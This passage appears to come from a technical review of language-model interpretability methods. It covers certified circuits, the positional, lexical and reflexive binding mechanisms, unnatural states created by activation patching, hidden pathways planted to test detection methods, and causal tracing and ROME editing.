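With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or reject a component would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to $r$ examples, where

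$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For photographs, Anani and colleagues mostly use $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives 1.17, so $r = 1$ and the guarantee covers a change to one photograph out of 50. For language tasks with 100 example sentences, $r$ ranges from 8 to 59. At the upper end, they delete 99% of the sentences each time, so a search uses only one sentence on average.

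The guarantee concerns changes to the examples used to find the circuit. It would no longer apply if we replaced all 50 photographs with cartoons. It covers only which components belong to the circuit, not what the network does with any given picture.

Anani and colleagues tested performance on shifted inputs separately. They disabled everything outside a class's circuit and checked how often the network still gave that class as its answer. These are their results for ResNet-101, an image classifier, and for GPT-2 small on a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses:

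| Test | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Harder IOI, new distractors | 79% | 85% | 91% |

They conclude that certified circuits capture the concept better, but they tested each image circuit only on photographs for its own class. A circuit that made the network answer "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. The certified circuits show signs of such a bias, because they still scored 98% on photographs of objects that belong to none of the network's classes.

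The certified circuits predicted the network's behaviour less well than the ordinary ones in every row. A circuit that is right 94% of the time is a poor predictor of a network that is right 7% of the time. In the circuit for digital watches, for example, certification removed components that respond to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. The circuit may detect watches better without them, but if the network relies on wrists, we need those components to predict that it will miss a watch lying on a table.

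The method is more convincing as a way to find components that persist. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search on shifted photographs, certified circuits generally overlapped with their originals more than ordinary circuits did.

### Three ways to find a word in a list

To find out which rule a network follows, we can write down several candidates and look for an intervention for which they predict different results. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) does this for questions about which things in a text belong together, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

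Earlier researchers, including Prakash and colleagues, had studied lists of two or three such pairs and found that models go by position. On this account, if Tim is in the fourth pair, the model works out that position and then fetches the food or drink from the same pair. The mediator is just the number 4, which is the kind of simple mediator that Weinberger's argument requires. But position had explained the models' answers less well in lists of seven pairs.

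Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered two mechanisms besides the *positional* one. In the *lexical* mechanism, the mediator is the word in the question, "Tim". The model finds the pair that contains Tim and outputs the other member.

In the *reflexive* mechanism, the mediator is a pointer to the answer. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a word can only contain information about that word and earlier ones. Suppose the text says that Tim loves tea, and the question is "Who loves tea?" The model can't find Tim by looking for a name whose activations contain information about tea, because "tea" comes after "Tim". But the activations at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim", so the model finds "tea" and follows the pointer.

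On an ordinary question all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so we can't tell them apart by checking whether the model is right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second text with the pairs rearranged: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They recorded the activations at its last word, in the layer just before the model fetches the answer, and patched them into the run on the first text. Each mechanism predicts a different answer:

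| What the patched activations contain | Value in the second text | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the pair | Second | Jam |
| Word in the question | Ann | Ale |
| Pointer to the answer | Pie | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | – | Tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might have copied the finished answer instead of a pointer to it. To check, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, which the first text never mentions. A copied answer would make the model say "cod", while a copied pointer would have nothing to point to in the first text. The model did not say "cod" with the original patch, but it did when they patched the next layer instead. So the model can name a food that is missing from the text, and the earlier layer must have contained only a pointer.

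### From two pairs to twenty

When the list had 20 groups of words, position still determined the answer almost alone if the patch pointed to the first or last group. When the patch pointed to a group in the middle, the model chose that exact group only about 20% of the time. Some of its other answers followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism. Many of the rest came from nearby groups, so position still influenced the answer, but imprecisely.

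Of the other two mechanisms, the reflexive one contributed more when the answer was the first word in a group, and the lexical one contributed more when it was the last. We would expect this from a model that processes text from left to right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar patterns in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks and two of the models on ten.

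Rai and colleagues' results on boxes fit this account. In a model with 7 billion parameters, their circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. They did not test which mechanisms were responsible.

Earlier studies missed the problem because they used lists of only two or three groups, which have at most one group in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the number of groups from 3 to 20 and found that position became steadily less reliable for those in the middle. They also padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences to match the length of the 20-group list. This made little difference, so the number of groups caused the decline, not the length of the text.

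Extrapolating the positional mechanism from two pairs to 20 would have given wrong predictions about the patching experiments. The predictions might still have been right for ordinary questions, but only by luck, because the other two mechanisms point to the right word when position is vague. Someone who knew that position becomes vague, but did not know about the other mechanisms, would have expected the model to make many more mistakes about the middle of the list than it has to make. When the researchers made the lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to words missing from the text, the model relied on position alone, and its answers scattered around the right place.

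### Combining the three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues next combined the mechanisms in one high-level causal model, following the approach of Pîslar and colleagues. It gives each group $i$ in the list a score:

$$\text{score}(i) = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so nearby groups get part of the score. Its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds a bonus to only one group. The model is more likely to take its answer from a group with a higher score.

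In the example with Ann and Tim, $i_P = 2$, $i_L = 1$ and $i_R = 3$. Jam gets the peak of the bell curve. Ale and pie are next to it, so each gets a smaller value from the curve plus a bonus. Tea gets only the low value at the edge of the curve.

To fit the weights, the researchers used lists of 20 and ran 150 patching experiments for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. They averaged the network's probabilities for each combination, fitted the formula to 70% of these averages, and tested it on half of the rest. The table shows how closely the formula agreed with the network for Google's gemma-2-2b-it. The texts contained clauses like "John performed rock music on the piano". The columns show which of the three items the question asked for.

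| High-level model | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bell curve for position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Predictions based on exact position, the accepted explanation, did worse on average than giving every group the same probability. They ruled out every group but one, and the network often chose one of the others. Allowing position to be imprecise removed much of the error, and adding the other two mechanisms removed most of the rest.

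The 95% agreement that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report is a Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 if they have no overlap. It is not the percentage of answers that the formula predicts correctly. If there were only two possible answers, and the network gave each a probability of 50% while the formula gave them 75% and 25%, the similarity would still be 0.95. The formula also predicts averages over 150 experiments, and its predictions for a single text may be less accurate.

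Part of the remaining error may come from interactions. The lexical mechanism had more influence when it pointed close to $i_P$, and less when it pointed close to $i_R$. The formula doesn't account for this, because it only adds the three terms. It still fits well, which suggests that the interactions are fairly small on average, at least in lists like these.

### Longer and more varied texts

The test in the table used new combinations of positions but the same kind of list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also changed the text, first by varying the wording. They chose at random from 12 phrasings for each group, such as "was left in box" or "ended up in box". The three mechanisms contributed much as before.

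They then put filler between the groups, with remarks like "this is a known fact". The pattern remained similar even when the text was about ten times as long. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence and information about position became less precise. At 10,000 extra tokens (words or pieces of words), almost none of that information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

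The fuller set of mediators carried over to conditions where position alone had failed. The same three variables still describe the model's behaviour on long texts, but their weights are different. Using the weights from short texts would overstate the lexical mechanism's influence at 10,000 tokens, so a forecast for long texts would require measuring the weights again.

Language models have trouble with information in the middle of long texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might be because the lexical mechanism weakens and the model has increasingly imprecise information about position. They have not tested whether the strengths of the three mechanisms in a given text predict which questions the model will get wrong.

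## When an intervention creates a state the network never enters

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated their three mechanisms by putting the model in states that no ordinary question would produce. Researchers often create such states because they can't otherwise tell which variable does what. But a patched network may get its answer in a way it never uses when nobody intervenes, so an experiment may seem to confirm a mediator that has no influence on the network's output for ordinary inputs.

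### Mixtures of two natural states

A *natural state* is a set of activations that the network could produce on an ordinary input without intervention. A patch combines some activations from one natural state with the rest from another, and the mixture may not be a natural state.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a circle to show how an intervention can create a state the network never enters. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. One input gives the state $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. If we take the first activation from the first state and the second from the other, we get $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Each value occurs naturally, but the two never occur together.

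Grant and colleagues prove that if the set of states a network naturally enters is convex, patching is guaranteed to stay inside it only when the set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each activation can take any value in its range, whatever values the others have. Activations in a trained network are usually correlated, so some patches will create states the network never enters.

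Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and DAS. All three methods produced states that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

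### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state is harmless if the rest of the network responds to it as it would to a natural one. Suppose the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by weights $W$, and the patch adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$. Then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so the addition has no effect. Changing the size of an activation is also harmless if later layers respond only to its sign.

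The divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations and three later units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network outputs "A" if the three units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each output has two natural states. To turn a B state into an A state, the experimenter adds the average difference between the two groups, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

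| State | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Natural A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B state after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |

The answer changes to "A", as the experimenter predicted, but because of $u_3$, which is zero in every natural state. We therefore learn nothing from the success about how the network normally recognises an A.

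The altered state may also respond to context differently from natural states. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context variable and a third possible answer, "C". The altered state still gives "A" in some contexts, but in others it gives "C", even though natural inputs never lead to "C" at those context values. So if a patch works in one context but fails to transport to another, the natural mechanism may have changed, or the patched state may have reacted to something that doesn't affect natural states.

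A divergence is harmful if we claim to have found the variable that the network normally uses. It can be harmless if we only want to control the network's output, because a hidden pathway may work as well as a natural one.

Grant and colleagues propose to keep DAS closer to natural states by adding a penalty to its training. For each patch, they average natural states that have the same variable values as the patched state is supposed to have, and call this average $h_{CL}$. They then penalise the distance from the patched state $\hat{h}$ to it:

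$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{DAS} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

Grant and colleagues also tested whether divergence matters for new inputs, using small classifiers and artificial data. Across 30 training runs, directions that produced more divergence in training had lower interchange intervention accuracy on classes left out of training, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that unnatural states and poor generalisation are linked, but it comes from a very simple setting. The runs also used different training losses,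 which may have affected divergence and generalisation separately. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway.

### Noise and similar words

Some ways of corrupting an input can also create unnatural states. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One replaces "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the numbers that represent the words, which gives the model an input that no text would produce.

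Earlier work using noise had located the important computation for factual prompts like this one in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in those layers was two to five times as high with noise as when substituting a similar word. The two methods also picked out different heads on IOI. With noise, one of the heads that detect repeated names seemed to harm performance on two of the three measures, although it normally helps.

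The attention of the Name Mover heads suggests why. On ordinary IOI sentences, these heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads attended to the other name in the same way. When Zhang and Nanda added noise instead, the heads split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered all of the lost score difference after the name replacement, but only about half of it after the noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

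Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend using similar words where possible. In some arithmetic tasks, the similar words gave the sharper peak. But using similar words only ensures that both runs start from ordinary prompts. Patching between the runs can still produce an unnatural mixture, as in the circle example.

### A direction that seems to carry the variable

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe how a patch along a single direction can succeed through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$:

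$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Here $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is *causally disconnected*. The variable $h_2$ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. The two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

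1. Patching $h_1$ gives (5, 0, 1). The output stays at 1, because it ignores $h_1$.
2. Patching $h_2$ changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs.
3. Patching both also gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1.
4. Now we patch along the direction in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise together. This replaces their sum with the source's sum, 5, and keeps their difference at 1. The only values that fit are $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$, so the state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

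The output is exactly what we would expect if we had found the variable that carries $x$, but we never changed $h_3$. The direction varies with the input because of $h_1$ and affects the output because of $h_2$. Our intervention kept the difference between $h_1$ and $h_2$ fixed, so changing $h_1$ also changed $h_2$, which is normally dormant.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. An MLP block between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Mover heads plays no significant part in the IOI circuit. They used DAS to find one direction in this block, and one in the residual stream after it, that seemed to carry the position of the names. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. In the table, a reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the other name on average.

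| What they patched | Reduction in score difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP block behaves like the one in step 4. Patching it changes the scores a lot, but patching the whole block barely changes them, and most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also gave an MLP block random weights and found a direction in its activations with a stronger effect than the original one, so a block can contain such a direction without having learned anything about names.

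They expect the problem to be common. An MLP block reads information that earlier layers have left in the residual stream for later ones, so some of its activations will vary with it. The block's output weights can usually write in any direction, including the one that later layers read. A block may therefore contain both ingredients that DAS needs, even if it plays no part in the task. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all the information must pass through, and checking more than the final output.

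### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry will be common, but they reject the word "illusion". They regard such geometry as a fact about how networks represent information, which researchers should want to discover. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the paper it answers.

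Wu and colleagues' technical objection is that removing a direction's disconnected part can make a correct direction fail. In the small network, $h_3$ is the correct direction. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so raising $h_3$ by 2 while lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves it unchanged, and part of the $h_3$ direction therefore counts as disconnected. When they remove that part and patch along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

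The test's result depends heavily on the length of the remainder. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling the remainder to length 1 would make the loss larger, but it brings the output to 5. The misleading direction from step 4 also gives 5 after rescaling. Both directions fail without rescaling and pass with it, so the test doesn't distinguish them. The test can be more informative in an MLP block of GPT-2, which has 768 outputs instead of one, but we can't rely on it alone.

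Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. They consider changing 4.2% of the answers a failure to find anything. A patch can also halve the score difference without changing what the model does, for example by lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so each direction may only have learned to return the other answer. Wu and colleagues say DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

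The two groups agree about the most useful comparison. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they too found a strong direction in the residual stream (an IIA of 70%) and almost nothing in the MLP block (4%). The groups disagree about how often a more convincing search would still mislead. To settle this, researchers need to know which successful patches work for the wrong reason, and they don't have that information for ordinary networks.

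### Planted pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to language models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the other, it chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet".

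A planted unit adds up the inputs of a later MLP layer with certain weights, and switches on only if the sum exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold just above the highest sum that occurred on any benchmark prompt. The pathways were therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers stayed the same. They used four designs:

- new units that directly favour one answer
- an extra input to one existing neuron
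- the same extra input spread over 64 existing neurons
- an extra input spread over 128 neurons, with each neuron kept within its normal range

In the last design, called *in-range*, only the combination of values is unusual, whereas in the other three at least one unit visibly behaves in a way it never does on the benchmark prompts.

Liu and Chen carried out 1,405,500 interventions in total. They ran the ones in the altered models twice, once with the pathways switched on and once with them switched off. If a patch produced the predicted answer only with the pathways on, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

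Measuring how far each patched state was from the natural ones did not reliably identify these cases. Among successful patches, distance to the nearest natural state was used as a test for whether a patch worked through a planted pathway. Its AUC-ROC was between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task, where 0.5 is chance, and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that patches that used a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. This doesn't contradict the link between divergence and generalisation that Grant and colleagues found, because they compared whole sets of learned directions, not single patches.

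Measuring how far an intervention moves activations from normal can still help rule out general disruption as the cause of its effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the same interventions at two adjacent positions in the text moved the activations about equally far from normal but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption can't explain that difference, but a hidden pathway that only one of the positions can activate still could.

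### A test further down the network

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each answer, record the range of values that each later MLP neuron takes.
2. Make the patch and note the model's answer.
3. Run the patched model again, but force every later neuron to stay within its normal range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

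If $D$ is the difference between the two answers' scores after the patch, and $D'$ is the difference with the neurons restricted, the result is

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D')\big)}{\text{median ordinary } |D|}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. A value of 1 means that unusual activity contributed as much preference as the model normally has in total.

For the three visible designs, the test identified wrong-mechanism successes with an AUC-ROC between 0.82 and 1.00 in all four models. But it is designed to find neurons outside their normal range, and these pathways put them there, so Liu and Chen treat this as a check that the method works at all. In-range pathways are a harder test. For these, they also tried moving the later activations to a nearby natural combination before restricting each neuron:

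| Model | Task | Distance | Restricting neurons | Natural combination first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
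| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The extra step helps in the three larger models, but on Qwen's gender task nothing the researchers tried was reliably better than chance. They regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

DAS searches for the direction that changes the answer most reliably, so it may select a hidden pathway instead of the natural mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained DAS with a visible pathway present, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the gender task came mostly from the pathway. This happened even though they used separate prompts for training and testing, as Wu and colleagues recommend, so held-out examples alone don't prevent the problem.

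The result depended on the task. On agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, about 46% in the larger Pythia model, and up to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen note that GPT-2's natural signal is strong on this task. DAS used in-range pathways less often, and they accounted for 6% to 25% of its successes on gender.

They also tried a *restricted* DAS, which could not use the directions that seemed to carry the genuine signal and so should have failed. On the gender task, it still changed between 8% and 26% of answers when visible pathways were present. Most of these successes, and all of them in GPT-2, depended mainly on the planted pathways.

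In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers largely solved the problem for ordinary DAS. On the gender task, the share of successes that came from visible pathways fell from almost 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. For restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the number of false successes, but at least 92% of the remaining successes were false. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on the larger models.

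### Models without planted pathways

These experiments show what happens when a convenient hidden pathway exists, but not how often one does. Liu and Chen therefore applied their test to the unmodified models, and added the IOI task for three of them. With whole-state patching, adding average differences, and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful patches had an HPC above 1 in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen.

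Even restricted DAS usually passed. In the larger Pythia model, when Liu and Chen excluded only the original DAS direction and one main component of the activations, restricted DAS still changed about a quarter to a third of the answers. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends over more directions than they excluded.

Qwen was the exception. On the agreement task, restricted DAS succeeded 154 times with one component excluded, and 49 of these successes had an HPC above 1. With four components excluded, 47 of 155 successes did. Both shares are about 30%, compared with 12% to 14% on the gender task. All of these cases came from patches at the last word and involved neurons that are active on ordinary prompts but that the patch pushed beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody planted the pathways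 and there is no switch to turn them off. Later layers may also have compensated when the test restricted the neurons, which would distort the score.

The low figures are reassuring for ordinary patching, which researchers use much more often than a search that excludes the most likely directions. But the Qwen cases show that even in an unmodified model, the success of such a search isn't good evidence of a natural mechanism.

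In the models with planted pathways, however, an HPC above 1 flagged 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes for visible pathways, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence against unusual combinations of normal values. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last word, so it would miss a pathway through attention.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that learned patches activated hidden pathways in unmodified models on natural tasks, mostly through attention. It also notes that a patch along one direction never moves the state further than replacing the whole state would, so a hidden pathway can become active without an unusually large change. It is a warning sign when patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state. Patching even the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered sound changed more answers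 (74.8%) than patching the whole residual stream (54.8%).

Mappings only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS have similar problems. *Parasite Features* reports that they produced spurious features in subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition. Each feature combined one direction that distinguished the inputs with another that steered the output.

### Forecasts for ordinary inputs

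A misleading mediator may still predict behaviour well on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. In the copying network, $h_1$ equals $x$ on every familiar input, so the direction from step 4 tracks the output perfectly. Suppose that $h_1$ is really $x + z$, where $z$ is another feature of the input that was zero in all the experiments. A new input with $x = 1$ and $z = 4$ gives the state (5, 0, 1). This state has the same value along the misleading direction as the familiar state for $x = 5$, so we would forecast an output of 5, but the network outputs 1.

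The forecast fails for the same reason as one based on a probe that has picked up a correlate. This case is worse because the direction also passed a causal test, which might have led us to trust it more.

New inputs may also activate a pathway that was silent before. Liu and Chen's pathways were silent on the benchmark prompts but may not be on other text, and the neurons' normal ranges were measured on the same templates. If a new kind of prompt pushed a planted unit's input above its threshold, the unit would switch on without any intervention. Any forecast can fail in this way when a variable takes an untested value. This gives some support to Wu and colleagues, because a pathway that doesn't explain the network's behaviour on familiar text may still contribute to its behaviour on unfamiliar text. But activating the pathway with a patch doesn't show whether any text would activate it.

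The safest check is to predict what the network does without intervention. If we think a variable carries the position of a name, we can look for ordinary prompts in which it takes different values, preferably ones where it varies independently of its usual correlates, and see whether the answers follow it. Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation comes close to this. Some of its patched states are probably unnatural, but its successes on shifted inputs still count because the researchers judged its scores by whether the model's ordinary answers were right.

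IIA has no such protection, because researchers calculate it entirely from patched runs. A hidden pathway is therefore another possible reason a high IIA didn't help Campos and colleagues predict which of gpt-oss's verdicts were correct.

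## Predicting the effect of editing, steering or retraining a network

A patch affects only one run. To change a network's behaviour in every later run, developers can edit some of its weights, steer it by adding the same vector to its activations each time, or train it further. Someone who knows which variables mediate the behaviour might hope to predict the result of each method. Steering looks the most predictable, because it changes a mediator directly and leaves the weights unchanged, so later layers process their inputs as before. Editing changes the weights in one or a few layers, and further training may change them in every layer.

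### Finding where a network recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find the activations through which a model recalls a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle", it goes like this:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations.
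2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model now usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the activations at one word and one layer to their values from step 1. Measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

This is denoising, and the recovered probability is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the noisy subject as the old input. Across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve learned information about a subject, which attention later copies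 to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting the fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP block first computes a list of activations, the *key*, and then multiplies it by a matrix of weights, $W$, to get its output, the *value*. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works in three steps:

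1. Find the subject's key, $k_*$, by averaging the keys at the end of "Space Needle" over a number of short texts.
2. Search for a value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace $W$ with a matrix that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs other memories as little as possible:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

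Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia.

We can use this equation to predict what the edit does inside the block. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

If $s(k)$ is 0, the block's output for that key doesn't change. If it is 0.1, the output shifts by a tenth as much as it does for the Space Needle. So we can calculate in advance which subjects the edit will affect at this layer. But whether a small shift changes the model's answer also depends on how the later layers respond to it.

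ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer for 99.8% of the facts in a standard benchmark, but ordinary further training at one layer reached 99.6%. ROME's success therefore doesn't show that tracing had found the right place.

### Tracing as a guide to editing

If tracing shows where to edit, then editing a fact should work best at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. Meng and colleagues had compared only averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They used ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by

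$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. They then fitted a regression for fact $i$ and layer $l$:

$$\text{score}_{il} = \alpha_l + \beta_l\, t_{il} + \text{error}$$

Here $t_{il}$ is the tracing effect, $\alpha_l$ allows some layers to be better for editing than others, and $\beta_l$ allows tracing to matter more at some layers than at others.

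The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13).

These numbers partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% in any of them. The results were similar when they measured whether an edit carried over to paraphrases or changed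 the answers for similar subjects.

One of the editing goals closely resembled tracing. The researchers added noise to the subject and then edited the model to give the right answer anyway. For this goal, tracing helped predict whether editing by further training would succeed, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in success.

### Why the traced layer need not be the best one to edit

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact and choosing where to edit it are different problems. Tracing finds the activations that carry the fact in the unedited network. To choose where to edit, we need to know where a new value would change the answer.

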